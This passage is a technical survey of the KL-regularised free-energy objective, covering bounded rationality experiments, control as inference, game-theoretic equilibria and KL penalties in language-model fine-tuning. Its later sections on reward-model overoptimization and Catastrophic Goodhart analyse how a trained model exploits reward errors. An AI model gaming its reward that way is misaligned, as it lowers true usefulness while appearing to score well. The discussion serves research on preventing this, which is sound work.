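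Research on "policy compression" applies a similar model to learned responses. A policy's complexity is the amount of information its actions carry about the situation, so an agent that does much the same thing in every situation has a simple policy. Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman, in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024), found that people tended to favour actions that are often right across situations, even where another action was better. This bias grew when people had more to remember, and time pressure also made their policies simpler. A softmax rule with a uniform default cannot produce this bias.

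### Where people depart from the KL cost

The experiments on time varied β. Varying the rewards, or what people have to tell apart, is a harder test for a KL cost, which does worse on it. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people a screen of red and blue balls and let them choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. People could look for as long as they liked, so anyone willing to count could always be right, but people generally made mistakes.

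In one of the four experiments, adding an action to the menu made people choose an existing action more often. Rational inattention allows this, since the new action can give people a reason to look more carefully. The free-energy objective with a fixed β and fixed default weights does not, because a new action can only take probability away from the others. Ortega and Braun point out that a new menu may change both the default and β. Allowing those changes would make the model consistent with the result, but it would no longer predict that adding an action can't make an existing one more likely.

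Another experiment changed the prize for a correct answer between two equally likely states. With a KL cost and a fixed β, the log odds of a correct answer are β times the prize. Somebody who is right 73 per cent of the time should therefore reach 88 per cent when the prize doubles and 98 per cent when it doubles again. People did respond to larger prizes, and 81 per cent of them made choices consistent with some cost of attention. But they typically responded less than the KL cost predicts, though more than a fixed capacity would allow, since that predicts no response at all.

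Dean and Neligh tested the effect of changing how likely each state was. Under the KL cost, moderate changes in these odds should affect how often people choose an action, but not how sure they are when they choose it. The traveller with β = 2, for instance, is 73 per cent sure that the bus is fast whenever she takes it, whether the chance of a fast bus is 0.5 or 0.6. Some of the data agreed with this prediction and some did not. Dean and Neligh found little sign that people neglect prior odds.

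The model fails most clearly in how it treats similar states. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so telling 51 red balls from 50 has no higher information cost than telling 60 from 50. If the payoffs are the same in two states, people should also behave the same way in both, but they were better at telling apart numbers that were further from each other. Adjusting a single β can't fix this. Caplin, Dean and Leahy also note that behaviour often violates the model's assumption that all states are equally easy to tell apart.

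The published version of Dean and Neligh (2023, *Journal of Political Economy*) reaches the same conclusion about costs that are linear in Shannon entropy. An earlier working paper, *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, also found that people respond too little to incentives, but the 2023 paper incorporates the overlapping material, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

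The models that fit Dean and Neligh's data best make nearby states harder to tell apart. They also replace the entropy cost with a more general one, or raise it to a power, which weakens the response to incentives. In some of these models, the cost of information is still the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, derives testable conditions for costs of this form and identifies experimental situations in which even this wider class is not compelling.

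These results limit the objective's use as an as-if model. It works best when the outcomes are distinct, the stakes are fixed and time varies. If the stakes vary, a modeller should estimate β separately at each level instead of using one value throughout. If some situations are easily confused, the modeller needs a cost that reflects how similar they are, which the KL divergence does not do.

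## Decisions in sequence, hidden states and several agents

In most of these experiments, a person's choice on one trial did not change what she faced on the next. In chess, a player's move affects which positions she faces later, and its value depends on how well she plays them. To model this, we apply the free-energy objective to whole histories instead of single actions. A history h is a sequence of states and actions, and U(h) is its utility. The policy p(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the world model w(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. Together they determine the probability of each history. The agent maximises the average of U(h) minus 1/β times KL(P ‖ P₀), where P is its distribution over histories and P₀ is the distribution under its defaults.

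### The soft Bellman recursion

The probability of a history is a product with one factor for each action and one for each transition, so the logarithm of P(h)/P₀(h) is a sum. Averaging that sum over histories from a known starting state gives

KL(P ‖ P₀) = average of Σ KL(p(· | s) ‖ p₀(· | s)) + average of Σ KL(w(· | s, a) ‖ w₀(· | s, a))

where both sums run over the steps of the history. The first part is the charge for changing what the agent does, and the second is the charge for changing how the world responds. The second part vanishes if P and P₀ contain the same world model. Only then does the divergence between histories reduce to a divergence between policies.

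With the world model fixed, we can find the best policy by working backwards. Suppose the utility of a history is the sum of the rewards r(s, a) along the way. The last decision is a single decision, and its value is the certainty equivalent. At the decision before it, an action is worth its own reward plus the average value of the state it leads to, and the agent again faces a single decision with those numbers as utilities. Repeating this back to the first step gives the soft Bellman recursion:

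Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ w(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ p₀(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a))

p(a | s) = p₀(a | s) exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Richard Bellman's original equation has a maximum over actions where this one has the log-average-exponential, and the recursion turns into his as β grows.

Suppose an agent with β = 2 and a 50/50 default can either take a sure reward of 0.7 or enter a room with the same three actions as before, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. A perfect maximiser enters, because it will take the best action once inside. The bounded agent allows for its later mistakes, so it values the room at 0.6545 and takes the sure reward 52 per cent of the time. Pitis gave axioms for a version that uses an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. Under that version, the room is worth 1.204 and the agent enters 73 per cent of the time. The two versions are interchangeable only if every state offers the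 same number of actions.

### Todorov's and Kappen's control problems

Todorov and Kappen arrived at the free-energy solution while looking for control problems that are easy to solve. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, does without ordinary actions. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and its cost at each step is the KL divergence from the "passive dynamics", which is how the system would move if left alone, plus a cost q(s) for the state itself. If v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s, then z(s) = exp(−v(s)) satisfies

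z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p₀(s′ | s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, so a standard linear solver can replace the search over actions.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives an example in which the controller can bias a fair coin and incurs a cost of 1 for heads. This is the imaginary adversary's problem with a fair bet at θ = 1, so it has the same solution, in which heads has a probability of 0.27 and the total cost is 0.38. The same method found the lengths of shortest paths in a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than dynamic programming, and every length was correct after rounding.

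Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* treats continuous motion with random disturbances. The controller pushes the system and incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the push, while the strength of the noise acts as the temperature. In one example, a particle drifts towards a wall with two narrow slits. While the wall is far away, the best policy steers the particle towards the middle, since noise will probably carry it towards one of the slits anyway. The policy commits to a slit only when the time left falls below a threshold, and stronger noise makes this threshold shorter. The method requires the penalty on control to be low in exactly the directions where noise is strong, so it does not cover every control problem.

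*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) connected the two approaches. It wrote the total cost of a Todorov problem as one KL divergence over trajectories, and recovered Kappen's problem as the limit of continuous space and time. Finding the best controls then becomes a statistical inference problem, for which approximate methods already exist. Approximate methods matter in practice because an exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory to plan how to stack just four blocks on six locations.

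### Optimism about chance

In Todorov's problems the controller can change the transition probabilities, and the KL divergence is the penalty for doing so. A lottery player can't change the draw, but if a modeller lets both p and w vary in the objective over histories, the agent plans as though it could influence the outcome.

This happens in the most direct way of treating control as inference, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out. The modeller adds an imaginary event to each step, "this step was optimal", and gives it probability exp(r). (Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps this below 1 and changes no choice.) She then asks which actions are likely, given that every step was optimal. If each action always leads to the same next state, the answer is the soft Bellman policy at β = 1 with a uniform default. If chance plays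 a part, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ w(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

The average over next states has turned into a log-average-exponential, as if nature's move were another of the agent's choices.

A lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 1, but this formula values it at log(0.9 + 0.1 × e¹⁰) = 7.70. With a 50/50 default, the agent prefers the lottery to a certain payoff of 2 by odds of about 300 to 1. In the distribution over histories that underlies this preference, the lottery pays out 99.96 per cent of the time. Raising the probability of winning from 0.1 to nearly 1 adds a penalty of only 2.30 nats, which is small next to a prize of 10.

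The formula makes disasters even easier to ignore. A gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise has an expected value of −7.3, but the formula gives it a value of 2.89, because the penalty for removing the bad outcome is only log(1/0.9) = 0.105.

With β in the formula, the lottery is worth (1/β) log(0.9 + 0.1 × exp(10β)), which is below 2 when β is less than about 0.15 and climbs towards 10 as β increases. The mistake therefore isn't caused by limited thinking, since a more rational agent does worse here.

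Levine's remedy is to hold the world model fixed and let only the policy vary. The lottery is then worth 1 again, and the agent picks it over the sure 2 only 27 per cent of the time. In inference terms, the modeller looks for the closest match to the "optimal" histories among those that the real world can produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. The problem doesn't arise in deterministic environments, such as the mazes that *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* starts from, because there are no chance outcomes to influence.

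Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, offer a more flexible remedy. They draw the problem as a tree and give each branching point its own β. A positive β suits the agent's own moves, a β of zero gives the plain average at a chance event, and a negative β describes an opponent. Backgammon needs all three because it involves the player's own moves, dice rolls and an opponent. The optimistic agent is the special case with one positive β for the whole tree.

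### Hidden states and the Path Divergence Objective

An agent often can't see the state it is in. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms and test results but not the disease. Her policy can depend only on her past observations and actions. A history now includes observations as well as states and actions. *Path Divergence Objective* (Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues, 2024) extends the free-energy objective to such problems.

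They then rewrite the objective so that utility takes the form of a probability distribution, the preference model:

Pref(h) = exp(βU(h)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(βU(h)) over all histories. Substituting this for U gives the Path Divergence Objective, which the agent minimises:

G = KL(P ‖ Pref) − average of log P₀(h)

G equals the constant log Z minus β times the free-energy objective, so the two have the same solution. In this form, the agent brings what it expects to happen closer to what it wants to happen, while avoiding histories that were improbable under its defaults.

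In its general form, G allows the agent to choose its world model along with its policy, and this brings the optimism back. The best distribution is proportional to P₀(h) exp(βU(h)), in which the lottery pays out almost every time. That may be a reasonable description of wishful thinking, but it is a poor basis for a plan. The algorithm and the experiments avoid the trouble by fixing the world model, after which G reduces to

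G = average of Σ KL(p ‖ p₀) − β × expected utility + log Z

The interest in writing preferences as a distribution lies mainly in a decomposition:

KL(P ‖ Pref) = pragmatic term + intention-behaviour gap − epistemic value

Epistemic value is the information the agent expects its observations to give about the hidden states. The pragmatic term measures how far its expected observations are from its preferred ones, and the intention-behaviour gap measures the same difference for its actions. Because the agent minimises the total, it appears to seek information for its own sake. Gavenčiak and colleagues count curiosity and novelty-seeking among the behaviours their model captures.

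The decomposition requires the preference model to assign the same probabilities to hidden states as the agent's beliefs do, given the same observations and actions. The proposed interpretation, that the agent cares only about its observations and actions, doesn't satisfy this condition, because if U ignores the hidden states, the preference model as defined spreads its probability evenly over them. For example, a doctor who has seen a conclusive test is certain of the disease, but her preference model still rates every disease as equally probable.

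To meet the condition, the utility function has to include the term (1/β) log P(states | observations, actions). This term averages −1/β times the uncertainty that remains at the end, so the agent prefers to end with less uncertainty. Its curiosity then comes from a preference the modeller put into the utility function. If the utility function contains no such preference and the world model is fixed, the agent values information only for the better or easier decisions it allows, as the formula for G shows.

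The apparent taste for novelty has a similar explanation. Suppose β = 1 and one action leads to a known outcome worth 0.5, while another leads by a coin toss to one of two outcomes, each worth 0. Minimising KL(P ‖ Pref) alone favours the coin toss, because its unpredictability lowers the divergence by log 2 = 0.69. The second term of G adds the same 0.69 back, so the agent prefers the known outcome.

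Other models minimise a divergence from preferred histories without such a correction. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) finds that agents of this kind seek information when there are hidden variables. They also match probabilities, as people often do, spreading their choices in proportion to the odds instead of always taking the better option. This loses a little utility where there is nothing to explore, but should help where the environment keeps changing. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) starts from the bounded-rational objective, arrives at a divergence of this kind and finds that it gives agents an incentive both to learn and to keep future observations varied. Whether a "free-energy" agent seeks information therefore depends on which terms the modeller keeps in the objective.

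### The algorithm and the T-maze

With the world model fixed, the soft Bellman recursion can find the policy that minimises G if it is applied to sequences of observations instead of states. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it computes the value of each action after each possible sequence of observations and assigns the Gibbs probabilities. This requires that the agent remember everything it has seen and done, and that its preferences split into parts that each depend on the hidden state at a single step.

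The running time is proportional to the number of possible observation sequences, so it grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four possible observations, ten steps allow about a million sequences and twenty steps about a trillion. Any algorithm that has to write out an action for every sequence will take exponential time. An agent too limited to maximise utility could hardly run this calculation either, so the objective remains an as-if model.

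Its developers tested the objective in a T-maze, a standard environment for studying information-seeking. One arm contains a reward of +1 and the other a punishment of −4, and the two arrangements are equally likely. A third arm contains a cue that reveals where the reward is, but checking it carries a penalty. The agent visits two locations, and the start counts as one, so it can stay there. An agent that maximises expected utility checks the cue and then collects the reward if the penalty is less than 1, and stays at the start if it is more than 1.

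The agents that minimised G changed their behaviour smoothly as the penalty for visiting the cue rose, and those with a higher β behaved more like the expected-utility maximiser. For β = 4 and a uniform default over the four locations, the recursion gives the probability that the agent visits the cue first as 84 per cent at a penalty of 0.5, 44 per cent at 1 and 10 per cent at 1.5. Knowing where the reward is raises the value of the second visit by almost exactly 1, as it does for the maximiser. This agent still sometimes visits the cue when the penalty exceeds the value of the information, because its choices are imprecise rather than because it is curious. Adding the preference for certainty would raise the penalty it is willing to accept by about 0.17.

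Two agents in the test ranked their plans by expected free energy, the quantity that active inference uses. The basic agent stopped visiting the cue once the penalty for visiting exceeded the value it put on information. The "sophisticated" agent, which accounts for what it will believe later, kept visiting the cue at penalties up to 1.5, where its average return was negative. Above 1.5, it entered a random arm to learn where the reward was and used its second visit to collect it. This earned +2 half the time and −3 the other half, an average of −0.5, whereas staying at the start would have earned 0. Expected free energy adds information in nats directly to utility, so measuring the rewards in different units would change these thresholds.

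An optimistic agent would do worst. If the agent with β = 4 could also distort its world model, it would value a first visit to an unknown arm at 0.83, although the true average is −1.5, and would see no reason to give up reward for the cue.

The maze is tiny and has a known solution, so the test mainly shows how the models differ. It doesn't show which of them describes people or animals better.

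### Quantal response equilibrium

When several agents choose at once, the value of an action depends on what the others are likely to do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds optimally to the others. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey weakened this requirement in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds noisily to the others' actual choice probabilities. In the usual version, the noise gives the logit rule, so each player maximises the free-energy objective with a uniform default, given the others' choice probabilities.

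Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001) includes a game that shows the difference. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the basic version, the 320 is an 80 and the game is symmetric. Row plays Top half the time in the Nash equilibrium of both versions, because Row's policy has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's payoffs are the same. Raising the 80 to 320 changes only Column's policy. Column now plays Left one time in eight, which keeps Row indifferent too. But the higher payoff should make Top more tempting, and Goeree and Holt's players, who played the 320 version once, chose Top 96 per cent of the time.

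In a logit equilibrium with β = 0.03 for both players, Row's log odds of playing Top are 0.03 × (320q − 40), where q is the probability of Left. Column's log odds of playing Left are 0.03 × (40 − 80p), where p is the probability of Top. Both equations hold at p = 0.85 and q = 0.30. Each player's own payoffs now affect that player's choices, so the prediction moves in the right direction, but not far enough. No common β raises the probability of Top above about 85 per cent.

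Giving each player a separate β allows an exact fit, with 0.28 for Row and 0.045 for Column. That fit is weak evidence on its own, because two parameters were fitted to two numbers. A third version of the game, in which the 320 becomes 44, is a better test. The table gives the percentages of Top and Left.

| Row's payoff for Top-Left | Observed | Nash equilibrium | Both β = 0.03 | β = 0.28 and 0.045 |
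|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48, 48 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 320 | 96, 16 | 50, 12.5 | 85, 30 | 96, 16 (fitted) |
| 44 | 8, 80 | 50, 91 | 39, 57 | 16, 77 |

The values fitted to the second game predict the third quite well, and much better than the Nash equilibrium does, but it is less clear what they measure. Nothing about the two roles explains why people in one would be six times as sensitive to payoffs, so the gap may reflect something the model leaves out, such as mistaken beliefs about the other player. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer study both possibilities in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. In one of their models, players differ in sensitivity and know how it is distributed. In another, players systematically underestimate how sensitive the others are.

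### Can quantal response fit anything?

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proved that the general theory can rationalise any distribution of behaviour in any one-shot game, even under strong restrictions on the noise. A good fit to one game is therefore no evidence for the theory.

The general theory lets the noise differ between actions, which is a problem because a modeller who can choose such noise freely can produce any choice probabilities. Suppose Top and Bottom are equally good, and the noise on Top is +1 with probability 0.95 and −19 with probability 0.05. The noise averages zero, as an error should, yet Top looks better 95 per cent of the time.

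Haile and colleagues discuss several ways to test the theory by adding assumptions. The logit rule adds a strong one, that the noise has the same distribution for every action. No common β fits the game with the 320 payoff, so this version of the theory can be wrong.

A weaker restriction still gives the theory some content. "Regular" quantal response functions are continuous, give every action some probability, make an action more likely when its payoff rises, and always give the better of two actions the higher probability. In the game with 320, Top is the better action when Left has a probability above 1/8, and Left is the better action when Top has a probability below 1/2. Every regular equilibrium therefore has Top above 50 per cent and Left between 12.5 and 50 per cent, whatever the shape of the noise. This rules out 81 per cent of all possible pairs of probabilities, and the observed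 pair is among those that remain. In the game with 44, Top must be below 50 per cent and Left between 50 and 91 per cent, and the observed pair again fits.

Holding the parameters fixed across games is a further restriction, and it made the last row of the table a real prediction. Both replies succeed, but they defend only particular versions of quantal response. Data from a single game could not contradict the general claim that players respond noisily to payoffs.

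### Free-Energy Equilibria

*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) combines several players with hidden states and decisions over time. Each player has a world model, a preference model, a default policy and its own β. A set of policies is a Free-Energy Equilibrium if no player can lower its own G by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Players may have biased or incorrect world models, but the paper's main mathematical results assume that every player knows the game and the others' policies.

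In a one-shot game, each player faces a single decision once the others' policies are given, so its policy must be the Gibbs distribution:

pᵢ(a) ∝ p₀ᵢ(a) exp(βᵢuᵢ(a))

where uᵢ(a) is player i's expected payoff from action a. With uniform defaults and a common β, this is exactly the logit equilibrium. What the new concept adds in one-shot games is the default, which is useful for players with habits but reopens the problem that Haile and colleagues raised. For any policies that give every action some probability, and any βᵢ, setting p₀ᵢ(a) proportional to pᵢ(a) exp(−βᵢuᵢ(a)) makes them an equilibrium.

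As every βᵢ grows, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, provided the default gives every action some probability. A player who deviates can change its KL divergence from the default by at most log(1/m), where m is the smallest default probability, so deviating can't raise its expected payoff by more than log(1/m)/βᵢ. In the matching game with a uniform default, no player could gain more than 23 units of payoff by deviating at β = 0.03, or more than 0.7 units at β = 1.

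Some Nash equilibria are never limits of Free-Energy Equilibria. Suppose two players each receive 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But in a Free-Energy Equilibrium, A is always at least as good as B, so the probability of choosing A never falls below its default value.

In a looser version of the concept, a mediator draws a joint plan at random, and each player decides whether to follow it before learning its own part. In the limit, this gives a coarse correlated equilibrium.

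One-shot games always have a Free-Energy Equilibrium. The formula above maps any set of policies to a set of responses, and the responses vary continuously with the policies, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of policies is its own set of responses. For games with hidden states and several steps, the developers leave open whether an equilibrium exists, because the space of policies has infinitely many dimensions and hidden information ties the players' problems together.

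The first reason is puzzling, because they define the concept for games with finitely many states, actions, observations and steps, where a policy is a finite table. The one-shot argument seems to extend to such games. If utilities span a range R, a player's best policy gives each action at least exp(−βᵢR) times its default probability. Restricting all players to policies that meet these minimums excludes no equilibrium. It also keeps the probability of every possible observation positive, so beliefs, and therefore responses, change continuously with the policies. Brouwer's theorem then applies as before. Games with no last step or with continuous observations would need a different proof.

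Even where an equilibrium exists, players may not reach it. Suppose the two players in the game with 320 take turns, each adopting the exact logit response to the other's latest policy. They settle into the equilibrium at β = 0.03, but at β = 0.05 each response overshoots and they cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely, unless they start there.

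## KL-regularised reward in the training of language models

Developers of language models adjust a model until its responses score well on the free-energy objective, whereas psychologists and economists fit the objective to the choices of an existing agent.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and therefore to every complete response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train the model on examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of its responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to maximise

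expected reward − w × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the model as it stood before this last stage, and w is the weight of the penalty. Each part corresponds to a part of the free-energy objective.

| Free-energy objective | Training of a language model |
|---|---|
| Action | A complete response to a prompt |
| Utility | Reward |
| Default policy | Reference model |
| Policy | The model in training |
| 1/β | Penalty weight w |

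Most of this literature uses β for the penalty weight, including the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). When such a paper sets β to 0.001, the inverse temperature is 1,000 and the penalty is very weak. The tutorial *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* is an exception and uses 1/β as the weight. Below, β remains the inverse temperature.

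Training software computes the penalty token by token. The log of p/p₀ for a response is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so 200 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.02 add up to 4 nats. The reward usually comes only at the end of the response. Within a response, the next state is the text so far plus the new token. There are no chance events between moves, so the agent can't be over-optimistic about them, a problem that can arise in some versions of control as inference.

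### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The best policy is the Gibbs distribution, which gives each response a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(β × reward). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model p₀ is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the Gibbs distribution is the posterior. Training a network to maximise the objective is then a form of variational inference, because increasing the objective reduces the network's divergence from that posterior.

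Rejection sampling illustrates this interpretation. The procedure draws a response from the reference model and accepts it with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward. By Bayes' rule, someone who learns only that the procedure accepted a response should assign each possible response its Gibbs probability.

Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-reward response, or a mixture of responses that tie for highest. A model asked for a poem would write the same poem every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent this, because always producing the single best output maximises expected reward. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, dialogue and code generation, among other tasks.

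"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" concludes that the method succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it. The paper notes that maximising reward alone makes models degenerate, while methods that minimise a different divergence, and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, work well. This is a good argument for having a target distribution, but it doesn't show that the Gibbs distribution is the right one. The exponentiated reward is evidence only because the developer treats it as evidence, and doubling β counts the same reward twice.

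Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The Gibbs distribution gives this relationship if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model. With a standard deviation of σ, the gain in reward is βσ² and the divergence is β²σ²/2, so the gain is σ√(2KL).

The Bayesian interpretation describes the end point of training with an explicit KL penalty. Some developers omit the penalty and stop training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result extends to that case.

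### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues use the Gibbs formula in reverse. Instead of calculating the best policy for a given reward, they calculate the reward for which a given policy would be best:

r(y) = (1/β) (log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + log Z)

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses, but it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))). Substituting the formula for r gives this probability in terms of the policy and the reference model alone. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

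Suppose people prefer the first of two responses 62 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response's reward is 0.5 higher than the second's. If the reference model finds the two equally likely and β is 2, the fitted policy should favour the first by odds of 2.7 to 1.

An observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot separate its utilities from its default and β. In language model training, the developer knows the reference model and sets β, and the Bradley-Terry model fixes the unit of reward. The reward is then determined up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the policy.

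In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than a standard reinforcement-learning method, and matched or beat it on summarisation and dialogue. Its formula has a weakness when the data contain only one judgement about a pair of responses, because the fit keeps improving as the odds of the preferred response over the other grow without limit. For that pair, only the limits of the network and the training time, not the penalty, keep the policy near the reference model.

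### Errors in the reward

The reward model only estimates what people want. Its reward equals the true utility plus an error, and the language model can raise its score during training by finding responses with large positive errors. The bound on gain per unit of KL also applies to the error, so the KL penalty can limit how far the language model exploits errors, provided that very large errors are rare enough.

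Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this exploitation in models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised against the proxies and watched the gold score, which first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted:

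- d(a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest;
- d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The values of a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. It then predicted new results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

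In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an explicit KL penalty helped only by stopping the model earlier. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. DPO and similar methods are also vulnerable to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also describes these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

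### Heavy-tailed errors

The limit on exploitation disappears when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for all t above 1. A policy that raises the chance of an error above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 1 in 1,000 gains about 15 in average reward, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. If it instead raises the chance of an error above a million to 1 in 100,000, it gains the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so the true utility hardly changes. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation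 of 1, a gain of 15 from the error would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

Light-tailed errors are harmless when they are independent of the true utility, because exp(β × reward) then splits into one factor for the utility and one for the error. As long as Z is finite, true utility has the same distribution under the Gibbs distribution as it would if the reward had no error. A larger β then always helps, and Kwa and colleagues prove that utility can grow without limit if it has no upper bound.

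To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence was so improbable that a policy using it one time in a hundred would diverge by 13 nats, while gaining less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, but it found no sign of a heavy tail.

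Independent, light-tailed errors would not cause the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on utility, for instance because the features that fool the reward model also make responses worse. In that case, a KL penalty offers much less protection, because it still caps the average error but doesn't stop the model from lowering true utility to increase the error within that cap.

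In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) connect the cap to the amount of data. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M such draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log 2M) on average. A KL budget of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, and a budget much above log M risks over-optimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies raising the budget by only about 2.3 nats.

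They tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak score, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for an exact formula. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with the Gibbs distribution, approximated by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt. They did not train any policies, so their experiments don't cover problems that arise during training.

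### Whether reasoning models need the penalty

When a model trains on mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, which weakens one of the main reasons for the KL penalty, and several groups have dropped it.

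The evidence on whether the KL penalty improves training is mixed. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters without the penalty, using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 54.0 per cent, and keeping the penalty made little difference. *APO* (2025), which studied models that also take images, found that training without the penalty gave better reasoning scores at most steps, but those scores later began to fall while the scores with the penalty kept rising. The model with the penalty did better on general benchmarks throughout. In *KairosVL* (2026), a model for interpreting time series did best with the penalty in the first stage of training, which taught it to perceive patterns, and without it in the second, which taught it to reason.

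*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for such disagreements. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, which preserves useful variety if the reference model is already capable but limits learning if it is weak. This explanation fits the *KairosVL* results only if the first stage produced a model that perceived well but still reasoned poorly.

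Some developers keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty kept long training runs stable but came to dominate the objective, so it periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same to stop a model from collapsing into very short answers. Under the free-energy objective, if each round reaches its optimum, five rounds at β = 2 give the same result as one round at β = 10 from the original reference model. Updating the reference therefore limits how fast the model changes, but gradually removes the protection against it ending up far from the original.

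### Loss of diversity

Models trained this way often get better at answering correctly on the first try (pass@1), but worse at finding a correct answer in many tries (pass@k, where k is the number of tries). With enough tries, the trained model sometimes solves fewer problems than the model it started from.

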